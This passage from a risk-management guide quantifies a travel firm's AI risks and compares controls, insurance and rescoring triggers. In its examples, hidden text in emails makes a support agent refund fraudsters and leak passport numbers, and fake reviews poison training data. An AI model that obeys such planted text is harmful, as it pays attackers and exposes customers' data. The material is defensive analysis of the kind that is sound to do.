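- Shadow AI: an employee uploads a tour group's passenger list to a personal chatbot account, the provider receives the passport numbers, and the firm pays €150,000 for legal advice, notifications and a client's claim.
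- Agentic misuse: after a storm, the support agent misreads the refund rules and pays passengers whom the airline should have paid, and the firm cannot recover €300,000.

### One incident, one row

Hidden text that makes the support agent pay a fraudster is both prompt injection and agentic misuse. If the firm expects 0.4 such events a year at €1 million each, a careless assessor could enter the €400,000 expected annual loss under both headings. Suppose also that €40,000 of that loss comes from fraudsters hijacking an unapproved agent that an employee has connected to the support mailbox and the refund system. The assessor could enter that €40,000 again under shadow AI. The register would then total €840,000 for an expected loss of €400,000, and a control that costs €500,000 a year would wrongly look worthwhile.

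The rule is to write one row per loss event and list its causes under it:

- An outsider obtains refunds and passport data through an AI agent: 0.4 events a year.
  - Hidden text reaches the support agent: 0.36 (18 malicious emails a year, of which 2% succeed).
  - Hidden text reaches an unapproved agent: 0.04 (a guess).

An assessor can decide whether two entries belong in one row by checking whether the cost of a single incident would appear in both. The storm refunds belong in a separate row under this test because they involve no fraudster and differ from the fraud cases in frequency and size.

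Listing the causes also shows which of them a control covers. A filter built into the support agent would not protect the unapproved one, so the firm should scan emails before any agent receives them. The payment system has to apply a refund cap to employees' logins as well, because an unapproved agent would use one.

### The five rows

"Before" means before the new controls but with the firm's existing passwords, backups and staff training in place, because nobody could sensibly estimate its losses without them. Confidence is high if the figures come from several years of the firm's own records, medium if they come from its own test or survey, and low if they are mostly judgement.

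| Loss event | Before | After | Reason for the change | Confidence | Owner | Rescore after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider steers an agent (prompt injection) | 0.4 × €1m = €400,000; score 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.4 × €50,000 = €20,000; score 3 × 2 = 6 | A refund cap and a list of permitted recipients limit the loss | Low: few known attempts | Head of payments | A new model or tool |
| Wrong refunds after a storm (agentic misuse) | 0.5 × €300,000 = €150,000; score 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.5 × €40,000 = €20,000; score 3 × 2 = 6 | The cap stops payments until somebody looks | Low: one near miss in two years | Head of customer service | A new refund rule or a higher cap |
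| Passenger list in a private chatbot (shadow AI) | 0.5 × €150,000 = €75,000; score 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.05 × €150,000 = €7,500; score 2 × 3 = 6 | Fewer people can export lists, and they have an approved chatbot | Medium: anonymous staff survey | Head of group travel | A new AI feature in office software |
| False visa advice (hallucination) | 20 × €1,500 = €30,000; score 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × €1,500 = €6,000; score 4 × 1 = 4 | The agent quotes a checked page or passes the question to staff | Medium: 300 answers checked | Head of customer service | A new model or source of visa rules |
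| Fake reviews in the training data (poisoning) | 0.1 × €200,000 = €20,000; score 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.05 × €40,000 = €2,000; score 2 × 2 = 4 | Limits per source keep most fakes out, and an old dataset speeds up repair | Low: no known case | Head of web content | A new review site |

The rows are in order of yearly loss before controls. The firm uses the scores only as labels, because ranking by score would put poisoning above false visa advice, even though poisoning costs €10,000 a year less.

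Even a medium-confidence estimate can have a wide range. The visa estimate assumes that 1% of the agent's 8,000 yearly answers about entry rules are false and that a quarter of those make a customer miss a trip. The 300 checked answers contained three errors, so, as with the insurance broker's sample, the true rate could be from 0.2% to 2.9%, and the yearly loss from €6,000 to €87,000.

### A detector or a limit?

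The firm has two ways to reduce the largest loss. One is to buy a detector that scans incoming emails for hidden instructions and halves the attackers' success rate. That would leave 0.2 events a year at €1 million each, an expected loss of €200,000 a year.

The firm could instead limit the damage. A cap stops the refunds at €40,000 a day, well above the normal €25,000, and a duty manager investigates whenever the agent reaches it, including at weekends. An outbound allow-list, which restricts the addresses to which the agent may send data, keeps the passport numbers inside the firm. Investigating the attempt still costs €10,000. The firm should expect as many successful attacks as before, but at €50,000 each they cost only €20,000 a year.

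With the detector, the score would stay at 12 even though half the expected loss has gone.

How wrong would the assumptions have to be for the detector to win?

| Attacks the detector stops | Loss per event with limits | Yearly loss with the detector | Yearly loss with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €50,000 | €200,000 | €20,000 |
| 80% | €50,000 | €80,000 | €20,000 |
| 95% | €50,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
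| 99% | €50,000 | €4,000 | €20,000 |
| 50% | €640,000 | €200,000 | €256,000 |

The detector has to stop more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. In Anthropic's September coding test, filters stopped only about 80% of the strongest attacker's successes. A filter may do better against ordinary mass mailings, but the firm would need good evidence from its own product before relying on 95%.

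The last row of the table shows a more realistic reversal. Suppose the bookings include medical notes, so the leak accounts for €600,000 of the €1 million, and the allow-list has a gap because the agent's messages load images automatically. The cap still reduces the refunds to €40,000, but the leak costs the full €600,000. A detector that stops only half the attacks is then the better choice, at least until somebody closes the gap.

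The frequency of attacks doesn't affect the order, because halving it halves both results. This helps, since frequency is the weakest part of the estimate. But frequency does affect whether either control is worth buying. If the limits cost €25,000 a year and remove €950,000 per event, they pay for themselves as long as an attack succeeds at least once in 38 years. A detector that costs €30,000 a year pays for itself only if an attack succeeds at least once in about 17 years.

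### Risk removed per euro

The refund cap also limits the storm losses, so its benefit appears in two rows, but the firm pays for it only once. Handling refunds above the cap and doing the duty manager's checks takes 500 hours of staff time a year, at €40 an hour.

| Control | Yearly cost | Expected loss removed a year | Removed per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund cap with a duty manager | €20,000 | €434,000 | €21.70 |
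| Outbound allow-list | €5,000 | €76,000 | €15.20 |
| Usage rule and limit on exporting passenger lists | €4,000 | €52,500 | €13.10 |
| Visa answers from a checked page | €8,000 | €24,000 | €3.00 |
| Limits per review source, old datasets kept | €9,000 | €18,000 | €2.00 |
| Approved chatbot for 60 employees | €18,000 | €15,000 | €0.80 |
| Detector, once the limits are in place | €30,000 | €10,000 | €0.30 |

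The cap removes €130,000 a year from the storm row alone, so it would be worth its cost even if no fraudster ever wrote to the firm. It is therefore a safe first choice despite the low confidence in the prompt injection figures.

The detector's rank depends on when the firm buys it. If bought first, it removes €200,000 of risk for €30,000, or about €6.70 per euro spent. Once the limits are in place, it can only halve the remaining €20,000, and that €10,000 reduction is less than the detector's price. The firm therefore has to recalculate the list after each purchase, and it should turn the detector down unless the email provider includes one at no extra charge.

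The approved chatbot costs €3,000 more than it saves through lower risk. That is equivalent to about six minutes of working time a month for each of the 60 employees who handle passenger lists, and the chatbot very probably saves them more time than that. Licences for all 400 employees would cost €120,000 and remove hardly any more risk, since the other 340 never see the lists. The firm may still want to buy them as office software rather than as a security control.

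At the low end of the visa estimate, the yearly loss is €6,000, and the checked page would save €4,800 but cost €8,000, so it would be sensible to check another 600 answers before building it. The cap and the allow-list can be added without better data.

### What the firm already has

Existing controls cover part of every row, which is one reason the new ones can be so cheap.

| Existing control | What it already does | What it leaves open |
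|---|---|---|
| Access management | Gives the support agent its own account, without administrator rights | The account is supposed to issue refunds |
| Backups | Restore bookings that the agent has changed, and earlier review datasets | Money and passport numbers that have left the firm |
| Supplier review | Checks the terms of the model's vendor | Private chatbot accounts and review sites, with which the firm has no contract |
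| Training | Teaches employees not to send passenger lists to strangers | White text that no employee sees, and visa answers that go out unread |

The firm also wants to show an auditor where the new controls fit. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and organisations can be certified against it. Its Annex A lists 93 controls, which the network security vendor NordLayer groups as organisational, people, physical and technological.

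SP 800-53 is NIST's much longer list of controls for US government systems. An overlay is a selection from that list, adapted to a particular use. NIST is preparing overlays for AI, but as of 20 October its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), offers only a concept paper from August 2025 and a discussion outline from January 2026.

In the January outline, NIST (2026) planned to publish a draft overlay for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures, by June 2026. The overlay for agents comes last in the series, which NIST hopes to complete in 2027 if it has the resources. The travel firm therefore cannot yet use the overlay that would best suit its support agent. It can use the controls NIST has proposed for predictive AI as a rough guide, and NIST describes the overlays as a voluntary starting point in any case.

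The Annex A names below come from Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* and from *ISO/IEC 27002:2022*, an overview of the companion standard. The matches are approximate.

| New control | Annex A | NIST's January outline |
|---|---|---|
| Refund cap | A.5.15, access control | AC-06, least privilege |
| Outbound allow-list | A.8.12, data leakage prevention | SC-07(10), prevent exfiltration |
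| Usage rule and approved chatbot | A.5.10, acceptable use | SC-43, usage restrictions |
| Limit on exporting passenger lists | A.5.15, access control | AC-03, access enforcement |
| Visa answers from a checked page | No close match | SI-15, output filtering, in part |
| Limits per review source | No close match | SR-04, provenance |
| Old datasets kept | A.8.13, backup | None needed beyond ordinary backups |

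Of the five threats, hallucination fits the Annex A controls worst. A firm could satisfy an auditor on every one of them while its agent still produced made-up visa rules. ISO/IEC 27001 allows an organisation to add its own controls, so the firm can list the checked page as one.

Even when the number matches, the official text may also not address the firm's problem. In NIST's outline, the notes on preventing exfiltration are mainly about attackers who extract a model or its training data, but the travel firm needs the same control to stop passport numbers leaving in an email. The outline also assumes the organisation already has NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which a firm this size may not.

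### One risk accepted and one avoided

After the checked page is in place, false visa advice still costs about €6,000 a year. An employee could read all 8,000 answers before they go out, but at three minutes each this would take 400 hours and cost €16,000. The head of customer service therefore accepts the remaining risk. The register records their name, the date, the amount, the reason and an instruction to review the decision if complaints exceed four a year.

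The firm avoids another risk by not deploying a feature. The product team wanted the support agent to change the bank account for a refund when a customer asked by email. This would have saved €15,000 a year in staff time. But the firm expected fraudsters to exploit it about 0.3 times a year at a loss of €200,000 each time, or €60,000 a year on average. Customers now have to log in and change the account themselves. The firm keeps a closed line about this decision in the register, because a new product manager might otherwise propose the same feature two years later.

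### One risk transferred, if the policy pays

The register's €20,000 for an outsider who steers an agent holds only if the limits always work. If managers lifted them for one busy week a year, about 2% of the time, a €1 million event would occur once in 125 years on average (0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 a year). This would add only about €7,600 to the average yearly loss, but a single event would cost the firm half of its annual profit.

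The firm pays an extra €12,000 a year for insurance that covers such an event above the first €50,000. The premium is higher than the average loss it transfers, as is normal with insurance, and is worth paying only because the firm would struggle to bear the whole loss at once. The firm also has to check that the insurer doesn't make the refund cap a condition of cover, because the insurance is meant for the week when the cap is off.

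One incident may need two insurance policies. The refunds are a theft, which usually falls under crime insurance, while the leaked passport data fall under cyber insurance. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that lists four kinds of AI loss, including payment fraud and a data breach, each involving different policies. The report doesn't specify which policy pays for which loss. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, warns of "gap risk", where no single policy covers the whole loss.

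Insurance policies used to cover many AI losses without mentioning AI, because nothing excluded them. That has begun to change, most clearly in general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that the insurance data company Verisk introduced an optional clause in January 2026 that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Verisk's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies. However, the research organisation RAND had no data on how many insurers have adopted the clause, according to Hinton's (2026) account of its study, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

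Reports conflict on whether cyber insurance still covers AI-related losses. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, writes that insurers are rapidly adding sweeping AI exclusions to cyber policies at renewal. But a specialist broker quoted by Davis, in *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*, has seen most cyber insurers confirm in writing that they still cover these losses. Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, counts more than 60 US insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but the count covers property and casualty insurance in general, and not all of the groups use the exclusions yet.

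Some insurers limit how much they pay for some AI-related losses instead of excluding them. Life Insurance International summarises an April 2026 Financial Times report on the insurers QBE and Beazley. A $5 million QBE cyber policy would pay only about $250,000 for "LLMjacking", in which criminals run up charges on a company's AI account. Beazley had drafted a limit for AI-related regulatory breaches but had not yet included it in any active policy. QBE said its main cyber cover still pays in full if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident.

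The broker Assured (2026) welcomes such ceilings because most policies had not mentioned LLMjacking, and says it knows of no insurer that has refused a cyber claim because AI was involved. This is mildly reassuring, but brokers earn money from selling these policies, many of the exclusions were only a few months old at the time, and a refused claim may never become public.

RAND found that most insurers neither include nor exclude AI losses explicitly, so a policyholder may be paid but faces a higher risk of a dispute. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Eight products advertise cover for hallucination and eight for data poisoning, but none does so for shadow AI, which several exclusions rule out. These counts are probably too high, because the paper relies mostly on insurers' public statements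 rather than their contracts.

Leung and colleagues found neither explicit cover nor explicit exclusions for agents that combine private data, untrusted text and an outbound channel. They argue that a company should first remove one of the three, because insurance is no substitute for a safe design. The travel firm's figures support this. Without the limits, an insurer would expect a claim of €950,000 every two and a half years and would have to charge at least €380,000 a year.

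Before renewing its insurance, the firm should ask its insurers to confirm in writing whether they would cover each of three incidents: hidden text makes the agent pay a fraudster, an employee uploads a passenger list to a private chatbot, and the agent pays wrong refunds after a storm. Cyber insurance is least likely to cover the storm case, because nobody has broken into a system.

### Events that force a rescore

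A yearly review is too slow for a system whose supplier can replace the model overnight. NCSC-IE points out that new vulnerabilities can appear after deployment as models, data and users change. NIST's outline suggests new vulnerability scans "after significant AI model or pipeline changes", but also warns that minor changes in configuration can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. The travel firm therefore rescores after any of these events:

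| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| New model or version, including a fallback model | Attack success rate and error rate, with the firm's own tests |
| New tool or permission | The largest loss that the agent could now cause |
| New data source, such as another review site | Who can write to it, and how much of the training data it supplies |
| New channel, such as a messaging app | How many strangers can now reach the agent |
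| Higher cap or longer list of recipients | The loss per event |
| New terms from a supplier or insurer | Data retention, and which losses the policy still covers |
| An incident or near miss, at the firm or a competitor | Whether the frequency is still plausible |

If the vendor replaces the model and the firm's tests show that attacks now succeed twice as often, the expected loss rises from €20,000 to €40,000 a year. Without the limits, it would rise from €400,000 to €800,000, so the limits also protect the firm against errors in its own estimates.

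A new tool can undo this protection. If the support agent is later allowed to book replacement hotels for stranded travellers, the refund cap won't cover those bookings. A fraudster could then have the agent book rooms at a hotel the fraudster controls. Whenever a developer connects a model to a product, OWASP recommends asking what the model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, and with whose privileges. The firm should ask this before switching on the new tool, and set a separate cap for bookings.

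Somebody also has to notice when one of these events happens. NCSC-IE found that few of the organisations it surveyed had any monitoring specifically for AI. The travel firm makes the owner of each row responsible for reporting changes, subscribes to the vendor's release notes, and has the payment system send an alert whenever anyone changes the cap. If none of these events happens for six months, the owners still review their rows.
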